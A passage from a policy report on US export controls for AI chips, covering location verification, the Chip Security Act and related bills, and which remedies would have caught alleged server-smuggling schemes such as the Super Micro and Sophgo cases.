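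Nvidia's commercial worry is also reasonable. China's internet regulator summoned the company in July 2025 over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied there were any. A legal duty to report location would give Chinese officials another argument against American chips, and customers elsewhere might share their doubts. But Nvidia needs a licence to sell Blackwell chips to China and has almost no prospect of getting one, so for those chips the sales at risk are in other countries.

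Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software that could estimate a chip's location partly from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers, which weakens any claim that location checks are impractical. Customers choose whether to install the software, so Reber's objection to hidden controls does not apply. It would also help an honest data centre find stolen machines. But a smuggler would not install it, which is the main argument for making the check compulsory.

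### The defence bill

Location verification may become law through the annual defence bill. The House text of 8 December 2026 includes the Chip Security Act and two other export control measures, according to a Bloomberg report that AIAIAI.FYI relayed. This section describes the bills as introduced, and negotiators may have changed the details.

| Measure | What it would do | Effect on server smuggling |
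|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Require location verification on exported AI chips | Could reveal diverted servers after delivery |
| AI Overwatch Act | Let Congress review and block licences for advanced chips going to China and other adversaries | Little, because smugglers do not apply for licences to China |
| MATCH Act | Press allied countries to match US controls on chip-making equipment | Little, because it concerns the machines that make chips |

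The bill had not become law by 9 December. The U.S. House of Representatives text, time-stamped 5:30 p.m. on 8 December, does not yet have a bill number. Bloomberg expected Congress to pass the bill within days. If it passed, the Commerce Department would still need time to write the requirement, which would not cover chips already in use unless their makers could add the feature through software.

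### What would have stopped the known schemes

Each remedy verifies a different fact, and smugglers would look for the fact that nobody is checking.

| Remedy | What it checks | Who bears most of the cost | A determined smuggler's likely response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-country licence | Destination and declared buyer, before shipment | Exporters, honest buyers and BIS | Use another country or an American front, or mislabel the goods |
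| Ownership checks | Parent companies and controlling shareholders | Sellers and data centres | Use nominee owners |
| Data-centre control | Who uses the computing power | Data-centre operators | Rent through resellers or from several unlinked sites |
| Foundry rule | The chip's design and its designer | Foundries and small designers | Register a designer elsewhere |
| Location verification | Approximate position of a working chip | Chip makers and operators | Keep the chips offline or attack their keys |

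A five-country licence would have required at least some of the alleged sellers in the Singapore case to name the Aperia companies to BIS. Reselling 917 servers to two other companies would have required further licences, as transfers within Singapore. Greg Lui's alleged exports through Malaysia and Singapore would also have needed licences. Someone willing to submit false documents might have lied to BIS too, but officials would have had a chance to notice $300 million of servers leaving a small supplier near Los Angeles.

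The rule would have stopped only part of Gatekeeper. Hsu told Lenovo that his first order was for a user in the United States, so Lenovo would not have needed a licence. He named a Thai company for the second order, and that delivery would now require a licence. The rule would not have stopped the boards that left for Canada labelled as adapters, which customs officers could have caught only by opening the boxes.

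In the Super Micro case, if Company-1 was in one of the five countries, a licence application would probably have drawn attention to it because its orders totalled $2.5 billion. But the forged leases and the replicas got through a company audit and were allegedly presented to a BIS officer, so a review on paper might still have ended in approval. Liaw also allegedly sought an alternative route by asking for more than 1,000 servers through a company in Japan, which is not on the list.

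Location verification would have been far more damaging to that scheme. If Super Micro's auditors had used a timing server in the region to query each server in August 2025, the replicas could not have sent a signed response because they have no working chips. The real machines in China, if still connected, would have responded too slowly. The defendants could have claimed that the servers were in storage and not yet plugged in, but an auditor could then have had a few dozen, chosen at random, switched on before Super Micro shipped any more.

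Timing signals would not have helped with Sophgo, because TSMC made the chips to the customer's design and Huawei had a strong incentive to leave the feature out. The foundry rule fits that case much better. Under it, TSMC could no longer rely on its own transistor count for a Chinese designer such as Sophgo, and would have to refuse the order unless Sophgo had official approval or BIS granted a licence.
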